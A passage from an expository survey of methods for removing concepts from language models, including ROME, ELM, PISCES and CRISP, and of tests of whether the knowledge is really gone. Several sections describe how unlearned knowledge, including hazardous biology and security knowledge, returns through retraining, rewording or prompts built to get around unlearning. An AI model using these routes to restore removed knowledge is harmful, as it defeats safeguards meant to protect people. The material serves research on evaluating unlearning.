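*C* summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and using its inverse keeps the change small for common keys. The added table is the product of one column and one row of numbers, so the change is rank-one.

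With this rule, W′k\* is exactly v\*. The values for other keys change in proportion to each key's overlap with *u*. For example, suppose u = k\* = (1, 0) and the edit changes Harry's value from (2, 0) to (0, 2). The value for the key (0, 1) stays the same. But if Ron Weasley's key is (0.6, 0.8), his value shifts by (−1.2, 1.2), which is 60% of the change to Harry's.

Hase and colleagues found that such edits almost always produce the new answer. But each edit replaces one association and leaves the rest of what the model knows about Harry Potter unchanged. A question that starts from Hogwarts rather than Harry uses a different key, so it may still get the old answer.

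Two later methods make many edits at once. MEMIT (2023) spreads them over several layers, and AlphaEdit (2025) restricts them to directions that should not disturb the knowledge researchers want to keep. In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025), Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues tested both methods for removing concepts. They removed eleven concepts, including HARRY POTTER, GOLF and URANIUM, one at a time from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They then asked the models 50 questions about each concept, along with questions about similar domains, such as *The Lord of the Rings* for Harry Potter.

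MEMIT reduced Gemma's accuracy on the target concepts to 16.1% of its original level, but it also reduced accuracy on similar domains to 38% and on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, to 56.9%. On Llama, AlphaEdit left 73.6% of the target knowledge in place. Neither method was designed to remove whole concepts, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that using them this way would require someone to list every relation in which a concept like URANIUM appears.

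### Pushing activations off course

Representation misdirection doesn't need a list of facts. It takes texts about a concept and trains the model to produce the wrong activations for them. In the version studied by Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, training minimises

L = α ‖h − (h₀ + c·t)‖² + β ‖h − h₀‖²

Here h₀ is the original model's activation vector at a chosen layer, and *h* is the corresponding vector in the model being trained. The first term moves the activations for texts about the concept a distance *c* along a fixed direction *t*, which is usually random. The second term keeps the activations for ordinary text, here from Wikipedia, where they were.

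Suppose two texts about the concept have the vectors (3, 1) and (−3, 1). Their cosine is −0.8, so later layers can easily distinguish them. If *t* is (0, 1) and *c* is 20, the vectors become (3, 21) and (−3, 21), and their cosine rises to 0.96. The vectors still differ by the same amount, but that difference is now small compared with what the push added to both.

A random direction is unlikely to mean anything to the model. Dang and colleagues prove that in a space with *d* dimensions, a random direction's cosine with any one concept's direction is between −ε and ε with a probability of at least

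1 − 2·exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2)

provided that ε isn't too small. With 4,096 dimensions and ε = 0.05, this is 98.8%.

They then tested what happens when *t* does have a meaning. They trained a probe to distinguish true answers from false ones and used its direction as *t* while making the model forget hazardous biology and computer security. They measured forgetting with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on these subjects, where guessing gives 25%. With a random direction, the score of Zephyr-7B, an open model, fell from 54.4% to 25.6%. With the truth direction, it fell to 28.2%, but the model's score on questions with a single right answer in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 39.0% to 44.9%. With the random direction, the TruthfulQA score was 38.4%.

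A direction from negative to positive sentiment had a larger side effect. The original model correctly classified 82.5% of negative film reviews. Using the sentiment direction to make it unlearn biology and computer security lowered this figure to 43.9%, while using a random direction lowered it only to 77.1%.

The gain in truthfulness may be partly specific to TruthfulQA, since the examples used to find the truth direction came from the same benchmark. The sentiment result is harder to dismiss. The model's handling of film reviews changed drastically, even though the reviews had nothing to do with the forgotten subjects. Yet its MMLU score was 54.8% after the sentiment push, close to the 55.8% after the random one. A good MMLU score, the usual check of specificity, is therefore weak evidence that an edit has left a model's other concepts alone.

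The experiments also suggest that forgetting depends little on the direction in which the method moves the activations. Random, truth and sentiment directions all brought the WMDP score close to chance, so the method seems to work by making the concept's activations hard to use rather than by finding and removing the concept.

### Using the model as its own classifier

Representation misdirection specifies what should happen to the activations but not what the model should write. ELM specifies the output. A model's predictions change if the prompt begins by describing the writer as an expert or a novice in some subject, and ELM uses the difference to work out which words reveal knowledge of it. The new probability of a token *x* is proportional to

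P(x) · [P(x | novice) / P(x | expert)]^η

where η sets the strength. Suppose a model is completing "Harry's school is called" and the only options are "Hogwarts", with a probability of 0.8, and "Eton", with 0.2. After the expert prefix the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and after the novice prefix they are 0.5 each. With η = 1, the probability of "Hogwarts" falls to 31%, and with η = 2 it falls to 5%. By Bayes' rule, the ratio also measures how much more likely the model considers it that a novice rather than an expert wrote the text, so the model acts as its own classifier.

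ELM then trains the model on three losses. The first trains it to match the new probabilities on texts about the concept, and the second trains it to match its old probabilities on other texts. The third is for smaller models, which otherwise tend to write nonsense when the concept comes up. For this loss, the original model generates continuations using the new probabilities, and ELM trains the edited model to produce them.

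The training leaves the original weights alone and learns a low-rank addition to the tables in the early layers:

W′ = W + BA

*B* is a tall, narrow table and *A* is a short, wide one. For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, an addition of rank 4 would have 32,768 adjustable numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Gandikota and colleagues report that restricting the change in this way limits damage to unrelated knowledge. ROME's change has the same form, with a rank of 1, but ROME computes most of it with a formula, whereas ELM learns its change from thousands of passages.

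ELM reduced Zephyr-7B's score on the biology part of WMDP from 64.4% to 29.7%, and its MMLU score from 58.5% to 56.6%. It also worked on larger models such as Qwen2.5-32B, which fell from 82.7% to 33.1% on biology and from 80.8% to 78.4% on MMLU. When the researchers trained Zephyr without the loss that preserves its behavior on other texts, its MMLU score dropped to 23.6%, about the same as guessing. ELM therefore needs this loss as well as the classifier to remove a concept without badly damaging the model's other knowledge.

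The evidence that ELM's output is fluent is weaker. The researchers measured fluency by how well a different model could predict the edited model's text, but repetitive text is also easy to predict. On this measure, Llama 3 8B seemed more fluent after representation misdirection than before any editing (4.1 against 9.1, where lower is better), although its MMLU score had fallen from 62.1% to 40.1%.

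*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) instead used a language model to rate the text from 0 to 2. Llama 3.1 8B's fluency on biological topics fell from 1.24 to 0.25 after ELM. Given the beginning of a harmless sentence about how viruses replicate, the ELM version continued with "blah blah blah" and wrote that it wasn't going to talk about that, which suggests it still recognized the topic.

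### Editing the parts that write a concept

ELM and representation misdirection let training decide which weights to change. PISCES, the method of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, tries to find the weights that encode a concept and edit those directly. Like ROME, it works on the second half of the MLP, but it treats the output as a sum:

MLP(x) = Σ aᵢvᵢ

Each vᵢ is a fixed vector in the weights, and aᵢ is how strongly the current text activates it. A single vector often mixes several concepts, so deleting it would remove more than the target concept. PISCES splits the vectors with a sparse autoencoder that other researchers had trained to break MLP outputs into features.

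To find a concept's features, the researchers choose a few closely related words and automatically add similar ones. To see which tokens each feature makes more or less likely, they multiply the feature's direction by the matrix the model uses to turn vectors into token scores. One feature they found for Harry Potter makes "Weasley", "Hogwarts" and "Malfoy" more likely. For Greek culture, they kept a feature whose top tokens were forms of "Greek" and "Greece", and rejected one that also included "Italians", "Austria" and "Egyptians".

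PISCES then measures how active each feature is in every MLP vector. If the highest activity of a Harry Potter feature in any vector is 6 and the threshold is 0.5, the method edits every vector in which the activity is at least 3. It replaces the activity with a negative number, −6μ in this example, rather than with 0, which would delete the feature. It then rebuilds the vector and puts it back into the model. For vectors that normally have negative activations, the method reverses the sign.

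The researchers tried values of μ from 4 to 50, so they always pushed the feature well below zero. Text about Harry Potter will still activate the same vectors, because the weights that determine aᵢ are unchanged in the edited layer, but the vectors now steer the model away from words like "Hogwarts". This is closer to an aversion than to ignorance, because the edit only has an effect if the model still responds to Harry Potter in some way.

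PISCES reduced Gemma's accuracy on the target concepts to 14.3% of its original level, and on similar domains to 84.1%. The figures were 15% and 53.9% for ELM, and 21.8% and 77.2% for representation misdirection. On Llama, PISCES and representation misdirection were almost equal (7.7% and 8.3% on the target, 87.6% and 86.7% on similar domains), so PISCES had no clear advantage in precision there. Its results depend heavily on finding suitable features. Across the eleven concepts, Gemma tended to lose more of a concept when the features matched it better (a correlation of −0.72 between match and remaining accuracy).

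### Making feature suppression permanent

Researchers can also use a sparse autoencoder to suppress a feature while a model runs. But the knowledge stays in the weights, so anyone with a copy of the model can skip this step. CRISP instead trains the model so that the feature doesn't become active.

CRISP compares texts about the target with texts on related subjects that the model should still understand. For each feature, it computes

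difference = active tokens in the target texts − active tokens in the other texts

ratio = total activity in the target texts / total activity in the other texts

The method takes the features with the largest difference between the number of target tokens and other tokens they are active on, then drops those with a low ratio of total activity on the two sets. Suppose a virus feature is active on 900 target tokens and 100 others, with total activities of 2,700 and 100. Its difference is 800 and its ratio is 27, so the method would keep it. A feature for the style of scientific abstracts might be active on 5,000 target tokens and 4,500 others, with totals of 10,000 and 9,000. Its difference is 500, but its ratio is only 1.1, so the method would drop it.

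It then trains a low-rank addition, like ELM's, to minimize three losses. The first is the activity of the chosen features on target texts. The second is the change in the model's activations on the other texts. The third is the same change measured on 20 harmless sentences about the target's general subject, to keep the model fluent on that subject.

On Llama 3.1 8B, CRISP reduced the WMDP biology score from 68.3% to 30.9%, while accuracy on high-school and college biology fell only from 76.8% to 74.1%. Representation misdirection reduced the WMDP score to 34.5% and ordinary biology accuracy to 67.8%. CRISP also preserved fluency better, though the fluency score still fell from 1.24 to 0.77, compared with 0.56 after representation misdirection. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote CRISP's 20 training sentences and the test prompts, and also rated the answers, which may have favoured CRISP slightly.

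Ashuach and colleagues give each method a single score that averages forgetting, ordinary knowledge and text quality. CRISP scored best of the three methods in all four of their WMDP comparisons. But for Gemma's knowledge of computer security, the unedited model scored 52.6 and the CRISP version 49.0. Because a model that has forgotten nothing can score higher than an edited one, the score isn't a good guide to whether removal was worthwhile.

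The chosen features also show that a feature needn't match a concept. Most of the virology features were about viruses, infection and immunity. But in Gemma, an automatic description labelled one as flowers, though it also responded to text about viral replication, and another as financial crises, though it also responded to poisonings and terrorist attacks. Perhaps the second feature represents something like DISASTER, or the autoencoder has merged several things that the model keeps separate. CRISP limits the damage from suppressing such a feature by doing so only in the target texts, so the model may still use the second feature in text about banks.

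### Making a known name unfamiliar

ELM is meant to make a model act as if it had never heard of something. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yamashita, Ito and colleagues, 2025) pursues the same goal through the model's activations. It builds on an earlier finding that some sparse autoencoder features are active for names a model knows and others for names it doesn't. After unlearning, the activations for "Who is Harry Potter?" should resemble the original model's activations for "Who is Jaime Vasquez?", an invented name.

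For every feature, the researchers subtract the share of unknown names that activate it from the share of known names that do. A result above 0.4 makes it a "known" feature, and one below −0.4 an "unknown" feature. They then train the model on nothing but the name to be forgotten, using the loss

L = Σ max(z + c, 0) over known features + Σ max(−z + c, 0) over unknown features

where *z* is the feature's activity before the autoencoder replaces negative values with 0, and *c* is 1. A known feature with an activity of 2 adds 3 to the loss, and one at −1 adds nothing. An unknown feature adds nothing once it reaches 1. Training therefore has a definite end point, whereas methods that simply make the right answers less likely can go on until the model collapses.

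The team tested the method on the models' knowledge about 100 real people. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on questions about them fell from 81.1% to 46.8%, and Gemma 2 9B's from 80.1% to 57.1%. Accuracy on other knowledge fell by less than two percentage points in both models. The best competing method lowered Llama's accuracy on the questions about these people to 56.9%. The team stopped every method before it did much damage to other knowledge. This makes the comparison reasonably fair, but each method could have removed more if the team had accepted more damage.

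Nearly half the answers were right, so the model clearly still knew about these people. One possible reason is that the loss applies only at the last token of the name, while the rest of a question can supply other clues. The method changes what the model does with a name, but a question can refer to the boy wizard with a scar on his forehead without naming him. The team tested the method only on knowledge of people, so it's also unclear whether it would work for WIZARD, which has no unknown counterpart as obvious as an invented name is for a person.

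### Harry Potter in two methods

Several teams have removed the concept HARRY POTTER from models, because it is harmless and models contain a lot of information about it. ELM fine-tunes the model to make text about the concept less likely, while PISCES finds features for the concept in the model's weights and removes them directly.

For ELM, Gandikota and colleagues took 3,000 extracts from the novels, each up to 700 characters long. They used the original Llama 2 7B Chat to calculate the usual, expert and novice probabilities of every next token in each extract. They then trained the low-rank addition until the modified model's predictions were close to the novice-like ones. Its score on a multiple-choice Harry Potter quiz fell from 66.4% to 38.3%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model kept about a third of its advantage over guessing. Its MMLU score fell from 47.0% to 45.3%.

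PISCES, a method from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, doesn't need the text of the Harry Potter novels. They took starting words from Harry Potter's Wikipedia entry, used them to find five suitable features in Gemma 2 2B, and edited the MLP vectors in which these features were most active. Accuracy on open questions about Harry Potter fell to 4.5% of its original level, while accuracy on similar fiction fell to 78.5% and on MMLU to 97.3%. These results aren't directly comparable with ELM's, because the models differ and ELM was tested on multiple-choice questions, a quarter of which a model can get right by guessing.

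The same team also ran ELM on Gemma and published some of the models' answers. When asked for the first name of Draco Malfoy's father, the unedited model correctly answered "Lucius". The PISCES version answered "Lionel" in an otherwise normal sentence. The ELM version called the question a classic joke and then produced a string of punctuation. If the goal is a model that seems never to have heard of Harry Potter, "Lionel" is the better answer, though someone who hadn't heard of him would be more likely to say they didn't know.

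ELM's trouble here may be partly due to the settings. The team tried values of η from 1,000 to 5,000. If η works as in the formula above, values this large give almost all the probability to the token with the largest ratio of novice to expert probability, even if that token makes no sense in the sentence.

### Comparing the methods

The table shows results for versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The first four rows are from Gur-Arieh and colleagues' tests on eleven concepts and give accuracy as a percentage of the unedited model's. The last two rows are from the CRISP experiment on biology and Yamashita and colleagues' test on people, and give accuracy before and after editing.

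| Method | What changes | How researchers specify the concept | Knowledge of the target | Knowledge elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME and its successor MEMIT | Output table of one MLP (ROME) or several (MEMIT) | A list of facts | 24.5% (MEMIT) | 58.7% (similar domains) |
| Representation misdirection | Weights in early layers | Texts about it | 8.3% | 86.7% (similar domains) |
| ELM | Low-rank addition to early layers | Texts about it, with expert and novice prefixes | 21.2% | 71.1% (similar domains) |
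| PISCES | Selected output vectors in MLPs | A few words, then matching features | 7.7% | 87.6% (similar domains) |
| CRISP | Low-rank addition | Features that separate two sets of texts | 68.3% to 30.9% | 76.8% to 74.1% (general biology) |
| Known to unknown | Weights, layer by layer | The name | 81.1% to 46.8% | 83.9% to 83.5% (other facts) |

The ranking of the methods isn't settled. Each team compared its own method with others that it had tuned itself, and tuning matters a lot. When Gandikota and colleagues used representation misdirection to remove Harry Potter from Llama 2, the quiz score was still 51.0%, and they acknowledge that a wider search for settings might have done better. Ashuach and colleagues got 34.2% with the same method on Llama 3.1, where it even beat their own method, CRISP, on their summary score. These measures are also based on a model's answers, and separate experiments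 test whether the knowledge is really gone.

### Where a concept ends

Suppose a method removes HARRY POTTER perfectly. QUIDDITCH, the sport Harry plays, should presumably go too, since it comes from the same books. KING'S CROSS STATION should stay, but without the hidden platform. It's not obvious what should happen to WIZARD, because the concept existed long before Harry Potter, but a good deal of what people now associate with wizards comes from him.

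One answer is to compare the edited model with one trained from scratch on the same texts without the ones about Harry Potter. Yamashita and colleagues describe this as the ideal, though training such a model for every deletion is far too expensive. The retrained model would still have learned WIZARD from Merlin and Gandalf, but the concept would be somewhat different, so an edit that leaves WIZARD unchanged has arguably removed too little. But this comparison doesn't fully settle what an edit should remove, because someone still has to decide which texts to leave out. Yamashita and colleagues choose those that contain the name, so a discussion of Hogwarts that never mentions Harry would remain.

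Psychological accounts of concepts make different predictions about how the edit would change WIZARD. On the prototype account, the average wizard would become older and more likely to have a beard. On the exemplar account, WIZARD would lose one of its stored examples, so a boy with glasses and a wand would be harder to recognise as a wizard, while someone who resembles Gandalf would be as easy to recognise as before. If WIZARD depends on a theory of how magic works, it might hardly change. Researchers could test these predictions by comparing a model's typicality ratings before and after the edit, but these studies measured only how many questions the model got right.

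The questions also cover only some of a concept's neighbours. For Harry Potter, Gur-Arieh and colleagues asked about similar subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings* and Marvel. Such questions can test whether knowledge of other fictional worlds survives, but not necessarily what happens to the broader concept WIZARD. Even on those questions, Gemma lost about a fifth of its accuracy when PISCES removed HARRY POTTER, and more than a third when it removed GUN. Gandikota and colleagues likewise say that ELM damages closely related concepts to some extent, and that changing one concept may affect knowledge throughout the model.

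In most of these methods, the researcher decides where the concept's boundary lies. CRISP protects the features used in its second set of texts. If that set has no stories about Merlin, the features those stories use may be removed along with Harry Potter. We therefore learn little from the result about where the model itself divides one concept from another. PISCES depends more on divisions inside the model, because it can remove only what the autoencoder has separated into a feature.

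The autoencoder's features didn't match the concept of URANIUM well. All seven that the team found were about nuclear matters in general, with top tokens such as "nuclear", "nuke" and "radioactive". After PISCES suppressed them, Gemma kept 36.8% of its original accuracy on uranium, compared with 4.5% for Harry Potter, which had its own features. The edit therefore targeted something broader than URANIUM and still left much of Gemma's knowledge of uranium intact. Accuracy on similar domains stayed at 91.8%, but this is weak evidence that the edit spared other nuclear knowledge unless those questions covered topics like reactors and radiation. Gemma may still have a separate concept of URANIUM, since a larger autoencoder might have found a feature for it.

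The wrong answers of edited models are another clue to what the model associates with a concept. After PISCES removed GOLF from Gemma, the model answered "pocket" when asked where the ball must be sunk, as if the question were about pool. With the Republic of Ireland removed, it named the Beatles, who are from the UK, as the best-selling Irish band. These replacements are close in meaning, but others resemble the missing word only in spelling. Without CANNABIS, the model wrote about "cannibal", and without GAMBLING, about "legal grabbing". These answers suggest that when a concept becomes unavailable, the model sometimes uses a related concept and sometimes little more than the form of the word. The paper prints only a few of them, so they can't show how common each kind of error is.

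## Testing whether a removed concept is gone

After PISCES edited Gemma to remove GOLF, the model answered that the ball goes in a "pocket". The edit may have erased what the model had learned about golf, or it may only have stopped the model from producing the right word. A method removes a concept if it leaves nothing about the concept in the weights, and suppresses it if it only stops the model from expressing it. Both can lead to the same answers, so a quiz score can't show which one happened.

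### What removal would mean

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal with the example of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If a method removes this fact, the weights it leaves behind don't depend on which year is right, apart from chance variation in training. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where θ stands for the original weights, U(θ) for the weights after unlearning, Y for the right answer, and I for the mutual information between the last two. If both years are equally likely beforehand, I is 1 bit when the weights give the answer away completely. It is 0 when even someone who could read every weight would have to guess.

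The definition covers only facts that nobody could work out from other information, so it suits dates better than concepts. A model that had lost everything it read about robins could still infer that they have wings from what it knows about sparrows. A better standard for a whole concept is a model trained from scratch without the relevant texts, which Yamashita and colleagues call ideal. That model may still guess well about the concept, but an unlearned model should guess no better.

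Researchers can approximate this standard on a small scale with TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They further train a model on all the authors, then try to make it forget some of them. They compare it with a second copy that was never trained on the authors to be forgotten. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, asked such a copy to name an author born in Astana in 1952. It made up an answer, replying that the author was renowned for historical fiction.

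Methods that intervene only while a model runs can't meet either standard. *K-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark, warns that they may leave the underlying representation intact. Changing the weights can remove a concept but isn't guaranteed to.

### Asking in another format

A model that has lost a piece of knowledge should fail questions about it in any format. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, tested this using four formats of questions about 200 famous people. The multiple-choice questions cover the same facts as the fill-in-the-blank ones. The spelling questions cover the same facts as the simple ones, but the model has to answer one character at a time and so use different tokens. The table gives the average probability that Llama 3 8B assigned to the right answer.

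| Method | Simple question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 46.1% | 77.5% | 71.5% | 42.5% |
| Training to refuse | 19.3% | 51.1% | 67.4% | 34.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 26.5% | 39.5% | 57.2% | 36.3% |
| Concept redirection | 13.1% | 31.3% | 54.0% | 30.3% |

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse, so that texts about a person become less probable. The team's own method, concept redirection, makes a rank-one change to an MLP, as ROME does. But it changes which person a name refers to in the model, so that "Stephen King", for instance, produces the representation of Donald Trump.

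Refusal training, which trains the model on questions and refusals, cut the probability of the right answer by 58% for simple questions but by less than 6% for multiple choice. If there are four options, guessing would score 25%, so complete removal would lower the multiple-choice score from 71.5% to 25%. Refusal training produced 9% of that drop, gradient ascent 31% and redirection 38%. Some difference between formats is to be expected, since people can also recognise an answer they can't recall. But refusal training also nearly halved the probability of right answers to simple questions about other people. The model seems to have learned to refuse a type of question rather than to forget anyone.

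The model might hold separate knowledge for each format, or it might have shared knowledge that training blocked from only some kinds of answer. Redirection supports the second explanation, because changing the representation of a name lowered scores in all four formats. This is modest evidence that the model has something like a concept of Stephen King that it uses across different questions. But in multiple choice, the model kept more than half of its advantage over guessing.

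Rewording a question can be enough to bring an answer back. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), models made many errors on the questions used for unlearning, but far fewer on reworded versions of the same claims. They showed more forgetting on true-or-false questions than on multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank questions. Ye and colleagues, however, found substantial forgetting on fill-in-the-blank questions, so researchers can't rely on any one format to reveal what remains.

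### What a benchmark score can hide

Of 72 papers from 2024 that Thaker and colleagues surveyed, 82% evaluated forgetting with one set of questions about the material to forget and another about the material to keep. They showed that a method can score well by telling the two sets apart. They put two questions in the same prompt, one about a forgotten author and one about a retained author. A copy of the model never trained on the forgotten author made up an answer about that author and answered the other question correctly. A model trained to favor refusals refused both questions. Another method uses a classifier to detect forbidden questions, but the classifier missed the combined prompt, and the model answered both questions correctly.

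A filter can pass the TOFU benchmark without changing any of the model's weights. The filter looks for the forgotten authors' names and replaces any answer involving them with a refusal. It blocked at least 99.7% of the answers about those authors and left all the others alone. On another benchmark, a classifier had learned to rely on the word "college", which appeared in the headings of many questions that the model was supposed to keep answering. Without the headings, the classifier was right only 37% of the time, which is worse than chance.

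Benchmarks can also miss damage to knowledge the model was supposed to keep. Thaker and colleagues took ordinary general-knowledge questions and replaced one wrong option with a term common in the unlearned texts. The right answer was still available, but the accuracy of a model unlearned with representation misdirection fell by 28%. The original model generally did slightly better after the change. A good score on retained questions therefore doesn't show that the model would still answer correctly when a question mentions the forgotten subject in passing.

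### Looking for a concept in the weights

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, looked for what unlearning leaves behind in the weights. Like PISCES, their method examines the vectors that add up to an MLP's output. It converts each vector directly into token scores and takes the 200 highest-scoring tokens. For one vector in LLaMA 2 7B, these include "Hog", "Herm", "wand" and "magic". The researchers call a vector with such a clear theme a concept vector.

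LLaMA 2 7B has 352,256 candidate vectors. The team discarded 30% based on their average token scores, had GPT-4 rate how clearly each remaining vector's top tokens pointed to one specialised topic, and then reviewed the best by hand. They kept only vectors from middle and upper layers, because those in early layers tended to represent general themes or grammar. This left 130 vectors for LLaMA and 245 for OLMo 7B.

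To check that the model uses these vectors, the researchers also ran a causal test. They added random noise to one vector, left every other weight unchanged, and compared the model's answers before and after. They kept the vector only if answers about its concept changed much more than answers about five other concepts. About a fifth of LLaMA's vectors and a quarter of OLMo's failed. The remaining 285 make up a benchmark called ConceptVectors.

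The researchers then applied several unlearning methods and measured how much each concept vector's list of top tokens changed:

overlap = tokens on both lists / tokens on either list

If 198 of 200 tokens stay on the list, the overlap is 198/202, or 0.98. Another measure, ROUGE-L, measures how much wording the model's answers before and after unlearning share, and gives 1 if the answers are identical. The table shows some of the results for LLaMA.

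| Method | Overlap of top tokens | Similarity of answers about the concept | Similarity of other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.988 | 0.347 | 0.377 |
| Gradient difference (also protects other text) | 0.988 | 0.372 | 0.449 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 0.983 | 0.377 | 0.461 |
| MEMIT, replacing facts with a dummy answer | 0.725 | 0.207 | 0.565 |
| Destroying the concept vector | 0.022 | 0.588 | 0.678 |

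Gradient ascent, gradient difference and preference training changed the answers drastically but replaced only one or two of the 200 tokens. In OLMo, such methods replaced about three or four tokens (an overlap of 0.96 to 0.97). They presumably suppressed the concept by changing how the model activates or uses the vectors, while leaving the vectors themselves in place. They also changed answers to unrelated questions almost as much, so they didn't suppress only the target concept.

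Hong and colleagues also found that some prompts designed to get around unlearning increase the activation of the concept vectors. For ten concepts, unlearning with gradient difference had lowered the average activation from 2.50 to 2.14, and two of these prompts raised it to about 3.1. The vectors therefore still respond to the concept. But the prompts raised activation by about as much in the original model, so they may strengthen a concept in any model rather than undo the unlearning.

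Destroying a concept vector with noise replaced nearly all its top tokens, yet the model's answers about the concept remained fairly similar to the originals. Hong and colleagues infer that other weights probably hold information about the concept too, even though they had selected concepts for which a single vector matters. Unrelated answers also changed, so the damage was less selective than the causal test alone would suggest. The researchers trained the damaged vector further after adding the noise, which may explain those changes.

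### Retraining on something else

Researchers can also check whether forgotten knowledge returns when they train a model further. If they train it on the forgotten facts themselves, they can't tell whether it is recovering old knowledge or learning the facts again. Deeb and Roger avoid this by retraining on different facts. In one of their datasets, each fact is the year of a major event in the twentieth century. They make Llama 3 8B unlearn five groups of 157 facts, retrain it on four groups, and test it on the fifth. The date of one event rarely gives away the date of another, so a model that had truly lost the fifth group should stay near chance. They measure

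recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

If the original model gets 80% right and the unlearned one gets 70%, the recovery rate is 88%. On questions with four options, a model that only guessed would get 25% right, for a recovery rate of 31%.

When damage to other knowledge was limited, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods tested, on both historical dates and groups of academic subjects. Much stronger unlearning did serious damage elsewhere and often still didn't prevent recovery. In other tests, models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge also retained much of it.

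They also taught the model invented birthdays for made-up people, then applied unlearning. The recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods, close to chance. Facts a model has just learned through further training may be easier to remove than facts from pretraining, which fits Yao and colleagues' finding that newly taught knowledge is fragile. So benchmarks such as TOFU, which teach the facts first, may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for BIRD or HARRY POTTER.

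To check that retraining can reveal hidden facts, Deeb and Roger built a model in which they knew where the facts were. They taught it birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%, but quickly rose to 83% after retraining on other birthdays. The test could still miss facts if each one were hidden in a different place. Results may also depend on scoring. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports recovery when researchers score a multiple-choice answer by the most probable letter, but no similar recovery when they use the most probable answer text. Deeb and Roger used multiple-choice questions for both retraining and testing, so some of the recovery they found may depend on that format.

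### Topic or sentence form?

In an experiment from *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), a model unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel, then reproduced it after further training on general descriptions of the characters that didn't contain the passage. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that the form of the sentences in the new training text matters more than their topic in restoring what a model has unlearned. In an earlier benchmark, texts on the same topic had restored the most knowledge, but the models had been trained for more steps on some sets of texts than on others. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps and took the best result for each, the same-topic texts lost most of their advantage. Even meaningless "Lorem ipsum" text restored Harry Potter answers about as well as text about Harry Potter.

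The researchers then made a model unlearn ten of TOFU's invented authors and tested whether it could name them. They trained some models further on other facts about the same authors, such as "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, Kuwait." They trained others on questions of the same form about different authors, such as one asking for the full name of someone born in Taipei. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, training on facts about the same authors brought back none of the names, whereas training on the similar questions brought them back quickly.

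This result is surprising because the training text about Al-Kuwaiti contains his full name. It may be another case of the reversal curse, in which a model learns to give a person's birthplace from their name but not their name from their birthplace. The questions about other authors can't have taught the model the forgotten names, so those names must still have been in the weights. Unlearning had mainly suppressed the standard phrases in the answers, such as "The full name of the author is", and had suppressed the names less. When the model relearned the phrases, it could produce the names again.

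To fix this, the team paraphrased the questions in many ways before unlearning. After 50 steps of unlearning with these paraphrases, the same retraining restored no names, and the model kept more of its knowledge of the other authors. This method may work less well for a broad concept such as birds, because the training data describes birds in far more kinds of sentences than a list of paraphrases could include.

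### Erasure in a network small enough to read

Nobody can list every weight that contributes to a concept in a large model. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, therefore studied two-layer networks whose weights researchers can read directly. Each network learns a formula such as

(x₁ and x₂ and x₃ and x₄) or (x₅ and x₆ and x₇ and x₈)

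and has to answer yes if every variable in at least one group is true. Each group stands in for a concept. Some neurons have large positive weights for the variables in a group and push the network towards yes. Others prevent false alarms when only some of the variables in each group are true.

The researchers erased a group with gradient ascent, a task vector or distillation. The task vector method trains a copy of the network to detect the group better, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. Distillation trains a student network to imitate the original, using only data without the group. The table shows how much each method changed the direction of the group's weights in the neurons that detect it (0 means no change and 1 means the new direction is at right angles to the old one). It also gives the median number of passes through the data before the network again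 detected the group at least 80% of the time, up to a limit of 60 passes.

| Method | Change in weights | Retrained on the erased group | Retrained on other groups | Retrained on all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 7 | 37 (54% failed) | 9 |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 10 | 14 (17% failed) | 10 |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 17 | All failed | All failed |

Gradient ascent and the task vector made the networks stop detecting a group but barely changed their weights. Training on other groups often restored the networks' ability to detect the lost group. The distilled network is the closest to one that never saw the group, and it regained this ability only when it was trained on the group alone. The three methods therefore look fairly similar when researchers retrain on the erased material but very different when they retrain on something else, which supports Deeb and Roger's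 design.

The distilled network also failed to learn the group when the researchers trained it on all the groups together. Kodama and colleagues suggest that its new structure has little room for another group. Slow relearning therefore doesn't prove that a concept was removed, since a network can be slow to learn for other reasons.

They also compared the direction in which erasure changed a group's weights with the direction in which later training changed them. Over 90% of the later change lay along the same line as the erasure, and in most cases nearly all of it did. For a group of four weights, a random direction would average about 42%. The researchers conclude that retraining retraces the erasure. However, the four variables in a group have the same role, so any training may tend to raise or lower their weights together, which could account for some of the match. It's also unclear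 how far results from such small networks apply to language models.

### Traces in the embeddings

Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, propose that removal often fails because it misses information in a model's embeddings. Their remedy, EMBER, collects the tokens from 300 sentences about a concept and 300 other sentences. It then breaks the tokens' embeddings into shared directions, each used by about 1% of the tokens, and selects the directions that belong mainly to the concept. Each relevant embedding *e* then becomes

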